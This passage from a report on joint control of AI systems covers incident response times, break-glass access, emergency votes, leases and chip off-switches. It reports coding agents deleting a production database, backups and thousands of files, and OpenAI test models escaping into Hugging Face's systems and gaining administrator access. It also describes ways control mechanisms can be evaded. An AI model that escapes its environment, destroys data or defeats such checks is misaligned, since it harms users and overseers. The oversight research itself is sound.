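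By the newsletter's count, users returned 163,000 COMP and still held roughly 200,000 in mid-October, so they had wrongly claimed about 363,000. More than half of that, worth about $60 million at the time, went out after the problem became public. A council able to pause the rewards within an hour or two could probably have saved most of that $60 million, but a pause like the one in the cancelled proposal would also have immediately broken the other companies' software.

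The delay gave people time to see that the first remedy would also cause damage, which a single signer in a hurry might have missed. But the same delay had not exposed the error in the original upgrade, since waiting helps only if somebody uses the time to check the code.

### How fast do AI incidents unfold?

Some incidents are over before anyone can respond. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September. In both cases, even a single signer who responded within half an hour would have been too late. Keeping the backups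 out of the agent's reach, or requiring it to get approval before deleting anything, would have helped.

The largest documented case of the year had both slow and fast stages. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI later found that, during this peak, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

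The table compares these speeds with the blockchain response times, assuming, generously, that someone raises the alarm as soon as each stage begins.

| Incident or stage | Duration | Signers (about 30 minutes) | Council (60–90 minutes) | Vote (days to weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion at PocketOS | 9 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Deletion of 48,000 files | Just over 100 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
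| Spread through Hugging Face's systems | Under 13 hours | In time | In time | Too late |
| Build-up in OpenAI's research environment | More than two months | In time | In time | Probably in time |

For the spread through Hugging Face, choosing signers over a council would have mattered much less than choosing either over a vote. A council that took 90 minutes would still have acted with more than 11 hours to spare.

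Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the peak of the attack had ended, and the company did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July. Forlini reports that OpenAI admitted some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. If five keyholders had controlled the model, an extra hour to collect their signatures would have made little difference compared with the days OpenAI took to notice the attack.

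OpenAI also needed nobody else's permission to stop its own model. It ended the test runs soon after investigating the alert, but shutting down the whole family of models took longer. Staff reported the shutdown complete by 23 July, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert. Response time in the formula has to include noticing the incident, finding every affected copy and carrying out the order, and lowering the approval threshold doesn't shorten any of these steps.

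Much of that work depends on the kind of incident. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, points out that a company can block a malicious customer's access to a model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader shutdowns, which take more coordination and disrupt more people. Whoever gives the order must first work out where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that measure. The keyholders could settle some of this beforehand by listing the possible measures and who can carry them out.

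### Why is AI harm harder to count than stolen money?

Compound's newsletter could report how many coins users had returned and roughly how many were still missing, because a blockchain records every transfer. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) drew on a detailed record of more than 17,000 events, but the company was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data. Even with a complete list of copied files, the company could not measure the harm, which depends on what someone later does with them. Stolen files are also harder to recover than stolen coins, because nobody can be sure that every copy is gone. Outages like the one at PocketOS are easier to measure in hours, though an hour offline harms some customers far more than others.

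This makes the damage rate a guess for most AI incidents, and the probability of the worst ones is also the hardest to estimate. In the worked example, without a limit on losses, the single signer is better than the council whenever the chance of an incident multiplied by the damage rate exceeds 4 per hour. A 10% chance of losing 50 per hour and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 50,000 per hour both come to 5. Blockchains have had enough thefts for designers to make a rough estimate of the more ordinary risk, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The standing cost is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how likely a keyholder is to misuse a very capable model and how much harm would follow. In the example, raising the damage rate from 10 to 100 per hour changes the best choice from the council to the single signer, and informed people could easily disagree by more than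 that about the damage rate of a serious AI incident.

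## How does emergency (break-glass) access work?

Break-glass access lets someone act in an emergency without the normal approvals, but it sets off an alarm, creates a record and leads to a later review. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass, which anyone can break, though the damage shows. Hospitals use an electronic version for patient records. Clinicians can normally see only the records their work requires, but an unconscious patient, who cannot give consent, may arrive on a ward that has no access to their history. If the software then blocks staff from seeing a drug allergy, the patient could die.

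Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that clinicians must be able to bypass access rules because care is too unpredictable for strict ones, and that in a crisis, getting the information matters more than privacy. Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a study of access control in Norwegian hospitals, cites Røstad's comparison of hospital systems, which allow access in doubtful cases, with railway signals, nuclear plants and banks, which deny it.

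That default is a poor model for AI because a doctor who wrongly opens a record exposes one patient's private information, while a keyholder who wrongly releases a model's weights may give a thief a permanent copy. The safeguards around the hospital override suit AI better.

### From the alarm to the review

*A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes break-glass access as an override with a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review. According to Hystad, hospital systems commonly also make the user retype a password, limit how long the access lasts, and require a new request for each part of the record.

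The same safeguards could work in the five-keyholder example. Suppose an intruder is stealing data through a tool that connects the model to outside software, and the cloud company's duty officer wants to cut the connection without waiting for four signatures.

1. The officer selects the emergency option and gives a reason, specific enough for someone to check later.
2. The officer proves their identity again, for instance with a hardware key, so that an unattended screen is not enough.
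3. The control software grants permission to cut that one connection. It doesn't release the key to the weights.
4. It immediately alerts the other four keyholders.
5. The permission expires after a fixed time, perhaps an hour, unless the keyholders extend it by a normal vote.
6. A tamper-evident log records the request, the reason and everything the officer did.
7. The keyholders review the case and decide whether the emergency justified the action.

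The alarm gives the other keyholders a chance to intervene while the officer is still acting. The record and the review can only deter misuse or reveal it afterwards. Expiry ends the officer's permission, but changes the officer has already made may remain. A patch installed during that hour would stay in place until someone removed it.

*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype of this kind for AI agents that manage cloud computers. Several independent checks, mostly automated, have to approve each risky request. In an emergency the required approvals may change, but every request still needs a documented basis, a narrow permission, a record and a review. Emergency permissions typically last 120 seconds, compared with 300 seconds for ordinary destructive actions such as deleting a server. Two minutes is long enough to cut a connection, but perhaps not to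 load a large model onto new machines.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, of which 2,000 were emergencies. Each permission covered one resource, compared with an average of 450 under ordinary long-lived permissions. As they acknowledge, such results show that the software enforced its own limits in a controlled test. The results don't show that it could tell a real emergency from a false one.

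### Four forms of break-glass access

**A sealed credential.** An organisation can lock a powerful key in a safe, in tamper-evident packaging. In the five-keyholder example, the key service would accept this key in place of four signatures. The key works even if every other keyholder is unreachable, but anyone who can open the safe can do alone what otherwise takes four parties. A more cautious version counts the sealed key as one signature, which makes up for one lost device but still requires three willing keyholders. The packaging reveals a theft only when somebody checks it, so the key service should also raise an alarm when anyone uses the key.

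The approval threshold could drop from 4-of-5 to 3-of-5 once somebody declares an emergency. An action would then be blocked only if three keyholders were unavailable or refused, rather than two. Under the earlier assumptions, the chance that too few are in reach falls from 2.3% to 0.1%. However, if the same three keyholders can also decide what counts as an emergency, the threshold is effectively always three. To avoid this, the declaration has to depend on something they don't control, or the lower threshold has to apply only to certain actions.

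The keyholders can approve a list of emergency actions in advance. Four of them might agree that any one keyholder may block a user, disable a tool or return to the previous approved version of the model. Anything else still needs four signatures. The list allows a fast response and limits what one keyholder can do, but it helps only with emergencies that somebody foresaw.

*Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to prepare such permissions for recurring situations. In one example, a doctor logs in from an ambulance with only a smartcard, over unsecured Wi-Fi. Stronger proof of identity would take too long, so the system reduces what the doctor can do. Designers mark each operation as must-have, nice-to-have or optional. Software then looks for sets of permissions that keep every must-have operation while limiting what an attacker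 could do with a stolen session, and an administrator chooses among them in advance. The ambulance doctor can still see the patient's profile, order tests and adjust the care plan, but may be unable to manage appointments or print reports.

A keyholder who has to log in with weaker proof of identity than usual could similarly keep the power to disable a tool but lose the power to install a new model.

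Emergency access can also be permitted until someone objects. For example, the developer could announce a repair and start at once, but have to stop if two keyholders object. Because silence counts as consent, two absent keyholders can no longer block the repair, but two who refuse still can. This distinguishes a refusal from a dead device, which a simple count of signatures cannot do. The method is suitable only for reversible actions, because an objection cannot undo the copying of model weights. It also depends on the notice reaching the keyholders. If an attacker cut three of the other four keyholders off from the network, only one could object, and the action would go ahead. A waiting period would give keyholders more time to respond, but it would delay an urgent repair.

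| Form | Who can act | If two keyholders are silent | If two keyholders refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed credential that replaces all four signatures | Whoever can open the safe | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Lowered threshold | Any three keyholders | The other three can act | The other three can act |
| Pre-approved list | Any one keyholder, for listed actions | Listed actions go ahead | Listed actions go ahead |
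| Permission until two object | Any one keyholder | The action goes ahead | The action stops |

### Emergency votes in Privocracy

Keyholders can also speed up a vote without changing who has to agree. *Privocracy* (Camponês, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for Linux servers. When a user wants to run a sensitive command, a group of administrators votes on it, and the command runs if the yes votes reach a set fraction, *t*, of the votes counted. Some votes may count more than others. To keep the votes secret, each voter uses Shamir's method to split a 1 for yes or a 0 for no into shares, and the software adds up the shares to get the total without reconstructing anyone's vote.

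An ordinary vote waits for everybody or for a time limit. If the user marks the command as an emergency, the software checks the total early, once a second share of the voters, tₑ, has voted:

tₑ = 1 − (1 − t) / 2

This is halfway between *t* and 100%. With ten equal voters and a threshold of 60%, tₑ is 80%, so the software checks the total after eight votes. There are three possibilities:

- If at least six people have voted yes, the command runs immediately.
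- If at least five have voted no, the software rejects the command, because at most five people can still vote yes.
- If four or five of the eight have voted yes, the result is still open, and the software waits for more votes.

Stopping a vote early doesn't change a result that is already certain. Once six of the ten have voted yes, the yes share is exactly 60% if the other four all vote no, and higher if some of them never vote. Five no votes likewise guarantee rejection. An emergency vote therefore never approves a command that the complete vote would have rejected, so it isn't an override. The late voters lose only the chance to record their disagreement.

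This guarantee doesn't depend on the second threshold, which adds a minimum turnout. If the first six voters all say yes, the result is certain, but Privocracy still waits for two more votes. The second threshold may also help protect secrecy, since anyone who saw a new total after each vote could work out how each person had voted. (In the intended design, an enclave counts the votes and reveals only the final result.) Camponês and colleagues describe tₑ as the point where a safe decision is possible in most cases, but they don't explain why it should lie exactly halfway.

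In a small group, the second threshold can delay a decision that already has enough votes. Under a 4-of-5 rule, *t* is 80% and tₑ is 90%, or 4.5 votes out of five, so the early check needs all five votes. Even after four yes votes, the software would wait for the fifth keyholder or the time limit. A 3-of-5 rule would need four votes before the early check. A key service that only counts signatures would act on the fourth signature under the first rule and the third under the second, but everyone could then see who had signed.

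An emergency vote also doesn't help when two of the five keyholders are missing. Privocracy is designed to cope with fewer than a third of its voters failing, or one in a group of five. Voters can name delegates to vote for them if they miss the deadline, but the protocol still requires a minimum number to vote in person. Delegation could cover for one missing keyholder. But if the auditor's vote passed to the developer, the developer would have two of the five votes, and the emergency decision would lose the auditor's independent judgment.

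The software is quick. Test votes took 0.2 to 2.9 seconds with four voters, depending on the network, and about 100 seconds with about 60. The simulated voters answered instantly, so real votes would take as long as people needed to respond.

Camponês and colleagues looked at nearly 2,800 elections of Wikipedia administrators to see how long people take to vote. Half the votes arrived in roughly the first fifth of the voting period, and three quarters by about the halfway point. A simple-majority emergency vote, for which tₑ is 75%, might therefore finish in half the usual time. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the Wikipedia figures are shares of the votes eventually cast, while an emergency vote needs 75% of all eligible voters.

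### Limiting what an emergency reveals

An override can also give its user far more information than the emergency requires. In DIPS, the records system that most Norwegian hospital regions use, emergency access opens nearly all of a patient's medical data, according to Hystad. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (Muslim and Grégoire, 2026) proposes releasing only the records relevant to the patient's condition.

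Under their design, a doctor requests emergency access by sending evidence from medical devices, such as the patient's pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level. Fixed rules convert the measurements into one or more emergency states, such as hypoxia (too little oxygen) or cardiac arrest. An approved table links each state to labels on the patient's past episodes of care. If S is the set of active states and E the set of links, the doctor may see episodes with any label in

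L = {l : (s, l) ∈ E for some s in S}

A separate authority then checks the request, which includes a digital fingerprint of the measurements, and signs a token that names the doctor, the patient, the permitted labels and a time limit. The system logs each use of the token for later review.

Muslim and Grégoire tested the design on synthetic records for six emergencies. When a record had 500 items, the system released between 7% (for low blood sugar) and 22% (for trauma) of them. When it had 1,000 items, the system released between 4.5% and 14.6%. These figures don't measure whether a doctor would have needed the withheld items. A wrong label could hide a dangerous allergy. If the measurements match none of the listed emergencies, the doctor gets nothing.

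The patient's wishes don't affect what the system releases. This keeps a missing or expired consent from blocking treatment, but it also overrides a patient who has clearly refused. A sealed credential likewise overrides keyholders who have deliberately withheld their signatures.

A jointly controlled AI system could use a similar table. An alarm about unusual network traffic might let an officer read the affected server's logs and close its connections, but not decrypt the weights or read every user's conversations. Changes to the table would need four signatures, so that no single party could quietly expand emergency access. The alarm would need protection because an intruder who faked it could open the emergency path, and network traffic is much easier to fake from a distance than a patient's pulse. If the authority that signs the tokens is offline during an emergency, nobody can use the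 emergency path.

### How often does the exception become routine?

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from Norwegian hospitals, whose records system relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used them so often and so widely that exceptions had become part of ordinary work. The log was too large to check for misuse, and many of the reasons recorded for using exceptions were standard phrases or otherwise uninformative.

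Hystad reports figures from Røstad's later work on eight hospitals in central Norway. In one month, staff used a general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all accesses, or about 225 times a day in each hospital. They used the separate option for true emergencies only 67 times. (Hystad gives this as 0.07% of all accesses, but the 17% figure implies about 0.02%.)

At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of the documents that staff opened. A third of the people who used it most did not consciously choose the reason they entered. In interviews with 17 frequent users, about half called the procedure irritating and half said people get used to it.

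*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites another result from Norway, where about 45% of users had opened roughly half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. The figures may come from the same logs as Røstad's research, so they aren't necessarily independent confirmation.

By 2014, many Norwegian hospitals had tied access more closely to decisions about each patient's care. Hystad surveyed users and system managers in several rounds and found that many old problems remained. Staff still often needed exceptions to keep patients safe, and nobody systematically followed up the resulting logs.

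Norwegian staff rarely used the emergency override option, but they constantly used the general one for legitimate work that the access rules had failed to anticipate. In DIPS, the standard reasons for using the general option include teaching, research, calls from patients and finishing paperwork. If the emergency option had been the only quick route, staff would probably have used it for much of this work. Keyholders of an AI system should therefore expect people to use emergency access for routine maintenance if that maintenance regularly has to wait for four signatures. A separate, faster procedure for minor repairs would help keep emergency access rare, though somebody would still have to monitor how people used that procedure.

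We can learn little about AI from the hospital rates, because thousands of clinicians open records every day, whereas five keyholders might make twenty decisions a month. Even if 17% of those were overrides, there would be only three or four to review. The comparison is closer if AI agents can request overrides, because software can generate requests as fast as a hospital or faster. He and Yu chose to make 20% of the requests in their simulation emergencies. With that share and so many requests, people could not examine each case very carefully.

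### Standing accounts or access on request?

A standing emergency account, whose privileges are always active, gives attackers a permanent target. In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, a white paper promoting their company's approach to data access, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) argue that such accounts often contribute to the incidents they are supposed to solve. Their example is a breach at Microsoft, where attackers entered through an old test account that still had high privileges and then read company email. The breach shows why unused privileges are dangerous, but the test account had been forgotten and was not a guarded emergency account.

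Bistolfi and colleagues propose replacing standing access with access on request. The emergency account could be used only to request further permissions. Several people would have to approve each request, the system would grant the permission for a very short time, and the security team would receive an immediate alert. Someone who stole the login would still need those approvals.

Under access on request, the person dealing with the emergency must get approval first. In the five-keyholder example, a request that needs four signatures is no faster than an ordinary approval, and one that needs three just lowers the threshold. Access on request works well inside a company, where a manager can usually find another approver. It works badly when the approvers are the missing keyholders, because the override depends on the people whose absence caused the deadlock.

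On-call deputies would reduce the risk that too few parties can be reached. Suppose each of the five parties appoints a deputy who can sign in its place, and each person is unreachable 5% of the time, independently of the others. A party is then unreachable only 0.25% of the time, and the chance that fewer than four parties can sign falls from 2.3% to about 0.006%, without anyone having to lower the threshold. But there are now ten keys to protect instead of five, and a war or network failure could cut off a keyholder and deputy together. Deputies also don't help when two parties refuse to sign.

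Another option is to divide the powers. A standing credential could let its holder cut connections and disable tools, while releasing or changing the weights would always require a fresh request and several approvals. Someone who stole the standing credential could interrupt the service but couldn't copy the model. The officer in the earlier example could stop the data theft within seconds, but would still need four signatures for a patch.

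## What happens when approval expires and nobody renews it?

Nobody has to revoke an emergency permission that ends after an hour. The five keyholders could also put a time limit on the model's ordinary permission to run, approving it for, say, 90 days at a time. The enclaves would then stop serving the model on day 91 unless four of the five had signed again.

Computer scientists call this kind of permission a lease. *T-LEASE* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) defines a lease as permission, granted by a resource's owner to a holder, to use a shared resource for a certain period. The holder can use the resource during that period without consulting the owner, and usually has to renew the lease afterwards. A lease is one kind of dead-man switch, a mechanism that acts automatically when an expected signal doesn't arrive. On trains, for example, the driver has to keep holding a handle or pedal,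 and the brakes come on if the driver collapses.

In the five-keyholder example, two keyholders had vanished and the other three could not approve a repair to a faulty model. With a lease, the model would stop when the current term ran out instead of running indefinitely, although the keyholders would still be deadlocked. A lease also makes the model easy to halt, since any two keyholders can stop it by not approving a renewal. They don't have to give a reason or even admit that they are refusing.

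Petrie and colleagues argue that a licence with a time limit is the only reliable remote off-switch for AI chips, because an owner could block any message telling a chip to stop. A signed order to stop would be quicker, but it has to travel over a connection the owner controls. If the owner blocked licence renewals, the chip would shut down when its current licence expired. So would a stolen chip kept in a shielded building with no internet connection.

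### Perimeter, where silence helped to authorise an attack

A dead-man switch can also start something. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, to make sure that its missiles could retaliate even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

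1. In a crisis, the general staff activated the system by sending a message to a radio bunker. The message contained part of the codes that normally prevented lower ranks from launching missiles.
2. Equipment in the bunker monitored communications with the general staff and watched for nuclear explosions nearby.
3. If communications failed and the equipment detected explosions, it formed a launch order and sent it to special rockets.
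4. These rockets took off and broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the country, bypassing the local crews.

In a test on 13 November 1984, one of these rockets relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched.

Accounts of Perimeter differ on how much people decided. Blair wrote that a small team carried out certain mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a hobbyists' page, says that launch authority passed to whoever was on duty in the bunker if the line to the general staff went dead. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but that official sources give no information about how it works.

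In Blair's account, the system could launch only if the general staff had activated it, its sensors detected explosions, and there was silence from the leadership. The designers had good reason to want evidence beyond silence, because a broken cable could cause it even if the leadership were alive.

A lease that only stops a model can rely on silence alone if an unnecessary stop does little harm. A rule that gives someone new powers should meet a much higher standard. Suppose that when three of the five keyholders have been silent for a week, the other two may change the model. Those two then have a reason to cut the others off, so the rule would need independent evidence that the missing keyholders were gone.

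### Off-switches built into the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of tiny dead-man switches into every AI chip. Each one, called a security block, controls a small but essential part of the chip's work, such as some of its addition or the routing of data. The block does that work only while it has permission, which it gets as follows:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once.
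2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the authoriser, which could be a regulator or a group of states.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the chip and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

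As in attested key release, the random number protects against replay, so the owner can't use a licence twice. The nonces are 128 bits long. Even if a million chips with a thousand blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new nonce would match an old one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵, having counted ten times too many licences.)

The many blocks are meant to protect against physical attack. Attackers can usually break into a system through one weak point, but here they would have to disable thousands of separate circuits without damaging neighboring parts of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100 AI chip.

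This design exists only on paper, and new chips take years to develop. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) earlier suggested a simpler version that existing chips might be able to run within a year through an update to their built-in software, though it would be easier to defeat by tampering with the hardware.

The usage allowance counts operations instead of days. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly describes licences for a fixed amount of computing, which a chip could measure in clock cycles or energy used. Nobody can extend such a licence by setting a clock back, but an owner can make it last longer by using the chip less. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator might secretly leave chips idle to save up usage, and suggest requiring usage reports. An allowance meant to last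 90 days at full speed would last 360 days at a quarter of that speed, so keyholders who refused to renew it would not know when the model would stop.

The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip is switched on. A brief power cut would wipe out weeks of remaining permission, and the chip couldn't do useful work until it received new licences. If the keyholders were deadlocked at the time, the model would stay off.

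### A check before every query

Mithril Security, a start-up that works with enclaves, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, have built a working demonstration of a very short lease. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a "custodian" who owns a valuable model and a "borrower" who wants to run it on their own machines. The custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights.

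The borrower starts an empty enclave, and the custodian's server checks the enclave's attestation before sending it the encrypted model. The custodian sets how many queries the user may make. Before running each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has queries left. If the custodian shuts the server down, the enclave refuses all further queries.

The lease effectively lasts for one query, so the custodian can stop the model almost at once. But the model also stops if the custodian's server crashes, so the borrower's service can never be more reliable than that server and the connection to it.

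Only one party controls the model in this demonstration. For joint control, the enclave could check with five servers and require four to agree. One server could then fail without stopping the service, but each query would have to wait for the fourth reply.

The demonstration used COVIDNet, a medical model, on an Intel processor. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) says the system may not be ready for real use because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still need countermeasures. It suggests that a country like the United States could one day lease advanced models to its allies in this way. The allies would then depend on an American server for every query.

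### Expiring rules and the hostage problem

The flexHEG proposal for AI chips includes the most detailed plan for expiry. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every approving state must sign new rules. They would give each set of rules a limited lifetime, such as three months, tracked by a clock on the device. If the owner hasn't installed a newer set by the end of that period, the device locks down. Without this limit, an owner who disliked a new restriction could decline to install it.

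Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so the approvers could quickly correct any bugs. The approvers could allow more time once the software was stable, and less if AI began to advance so fast that the rules needed frequent changes.

Petrie and Aarne describe a related method, in which each device must regularly get a new licence that specifies the oldest version of the rules it may use. A device stops if its licence has run out or its rules are too old. If licences last three months, an owner can still ignore a new rule for up to three months.

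When new rules need everyone's signature, any approver can use the threat of expiry to demand concessions from the others. Suppose the current rules expire on 31 March, and one of five approvers refuses to sign the next set until the others make a trade concession. If they don't give in, every device locks down on 1 April. The approver making the threat would normally suffer too. But Aarne and Petrie point out that it might have found a secret way to bypass the lock on its own chips, in which case the lockdown would disable only its rivals' chips.

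The proposal lets some fraction of the approvers extend the old rules. If three of the five can do this, a single refusal can't cause a shutdown. The chips keep running under the old rules, including any flaws in them. The three approvers can't close a security hole or add a restriction if either of the others opposes it. The proposal sets no limit on how long they can keep extending the old rules.

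The power to extend creates a new way to cheat. Suppose all five approvers learn of a serious risk and sign stricter rules. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old rules and uses it in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist, so the approver gains an advantage over the four that keep to the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie propose several remedies. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, but this brings back the hostage problem, as the table shows for five approvers.

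| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers needed to extend the old rules secretly | Approvers needed to force a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

A small group has less room for compromise. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can secretly extend the old rules or threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, since two approvers could use it to demand more safety or a fairer share of the benefits.

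The approvers could also require chips to attest which rules they are running, and prevent a chip from returning to old rules once it has installed new ones. A state might still claim that some of its chips were lost in transit, then use them in a secret data centre. This is less of a worry in the five-keyholder example, where the model runs in one known data centre and the keyholders can ask every machine for an attestation.

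A third remedy would keep each approver's signing key inside a tamper-proof processor that puts a serial number or a time on everything it signs and will not sign two sets of rules for the same period. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The method would work only if no other copy of the key existed, so a broken processor would be a much bigger problem.

Aarne and Petrie also consider doing without extensions, on the view described earlier that AI development should require every major stakeholder's consent. Expiry would then give each state a stronger veto than the power to block a new rule, because it could consent to development and later end it by staying silent.

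### What could still run after expiry?

Expiry would be less disruptive if the chips could fall back on a limited set of permitted uses. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It would take effect when the current rules or licence ran out, and nobody could revoke it.

Petrie and colleagues suggest two kinds of use that it might permit. One is any computing on a cluster of chips too small to do anything highly dangerous. The device would have to check the cluster's size and the speed of its outside connections to make sure it wasn't secretly part of a larger one. The other is the irrevocably approved work described earlier, such as ordinary use of a tested model. If the authorities approved most popular models, the chips that serve them could always operate without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one.

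Aarne and Petrie think a generous baseline might make the power to extend old rules unnecessary, because expiry would no longer be a catastrophe. States might also accept majority votes on new rules if they could fall back on the baseline when they lost.

But if nobody can take the baseline away, nobody can force owners to install a correction to it, so they could keep using any loophole it contains. It is also hard to choose how much the baseline should allow. If it allows too much, the approvers lose most of their control over the chips, and if it allows too little, expiry is almost the same as a full shutdown. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions of the technology.

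NVIDIA already sells something similar for commercial reasons. Its virtual GPU software divides a graphics chip among several virtual machines, each of which borrows a licence from a server. According to NVIDIA's *Client Licensing User Guide*, a machine without a licence starts at full capability, then loses performance after 20 minutes and again after 24 hours. NVIDIA's *About GRID Licensing Reference* lists the restrictions, which include a limit of three frames per second and the loss of CUDA, the NVIDIA platform that most AI software needs. An unlicensed machine can therefore still display a slow picture, but it can't run most AI software.

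Gradual restrictions give the customer time to fix a licensing problem. For a jointly controlled model, the enclaves could first turn away new users, then disable the model's tools, and stop it completely a day later. This would work well if approval had expired because a keyholder was on holiday. But if two keyholders had refused to renew because the model was helping an intruder, the delay would give the intruder another day to use it.

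### How long should a lease last?

A longer lease delays a deliberate stop but makes accidental stops less frequent. If two of the five keyholders decide to withdraw their approval the day after signing a 90-day lease, the model can run for another 89 days, whereas with a ten-minute lease it would stop within ten minutes.

But a ten-minute lease must be renewed 6 times an hour, or 12,960 times in 90 days. The last column of the table assumes that one renewal in 10,000 fails by accident, that failures are independent, and that the model stops whenever a renewal fails.

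| Length of lease | Longest a refused model can keep running | Renewals in 90 days | Expected accidental stops in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 90 days | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 1 day | 1 day | 90 | 0.009 |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 2,160 | 0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 12,960 | 1.3 |

With the ten-minute lease, there is a 73% chance of at least one accidental stop in the 90 days.

A grace period can prevent most of these stops. Suppose the model stops only if two renewals in a row fail. If failures are independent, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 100 million at each renewal, and the expected number of accidental stops in 90 days falls from 1.3 to about 0.00013. But a model that is refused renewal can run for 20 minutes instead of ten.

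Real failures tend to come together, however. A network fault that lasts an hour makes six renewals in a row fail, so the grace period has to be longer than the faults it is meant to cover. Petrie suggests making licences valid for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection. Expiry would then be too slow to stop some attacks. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours, and a licence with two days left would not have stopped them even if every authoriser had refused to renew it from the start. Keyholders who want to tolerate long network faults therefore also need a direct order to stop, with the lease as a backup in case somebody blocks it.

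Renewing early gives more warning of a lapse without lengthening the lease. Petrie and colleagues suggest this for states that voluntarily commit their chips to certain rules for a fixed time. If each state promises to renew some time before its commitment expires, the others can see in advance that one may be backing out. The five keyholders could similarly renew their 90-day lease every 60 days, which would leave a month to find a missing signatory or settle a dispute.

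The designers also have to decide what happens during the grace period. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Chubby, a Google service that helps other programs coordinate their work, handles this. When a program loses contact with Chubby's main server, it stops sending new requests, clears its stored data, and waits up to 45 seconds to reconnect before giving up. A model in its grace period could likewise finish the queries it had already started but accept no new ones.

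If the main server fails, its replacement has to wait for the old lease to expire, according to slides from the University of Washington. A second data centre taking over a jointly controlled model should do the same, or two copies might run at once. Leases can also create a lot of traffic. According to the slides, about 93% of the roughly 2,000 calls Chubby received each second were only to keep connections alive.

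Frequent renewals are practical for computers but not for people. If five keyholders sign by hand and each is unreachable 5% of the time, a daily renewal that needs four signatures fails 2.3% of the time, or about twice in 90 days. A ten-minute lease would need almost 52,000 signatures over the same period, so the keyholders would have to let their servers sign automatically.

When servers sign automatically, a missing signature shows that a server has failed or that somebody has switched it off. If a keyholder falls ill or a thief takes over their server, the server continues to approve the model. One solution would be a second lease on the servers, so that each signs automatically only if its owner has manually confirmed within the past week that it should.

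In *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware requirements, Davidad suggested that chips should be able to receive new rules about every ten minutes so that authorities could respond to an AI catastrophe. Davidad also wanted owners to be sure that no authority had a secret way to shut down their systems. A short lease doesn't fit well with that aim, because two keyholders could let it lapse by switching off their signing servers and blame a technical fault. The keyholders could agree that anyone who declines to renew must sign a refusal, which would at least distinguish open refusal from unexplained silence.

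### Clocks and the renewal channel

A lease measured in days needs a clock that the machine's operator can't change. Enclaves are weak in this respect because the operating system, which they are designed not to trust, usually controls their access to the time, as *SoK* (2025) and other studies of enclave security explain. *SoK* describes Intel's own function for trusted time as "vulnerable to delay attacks by a compromised OS".

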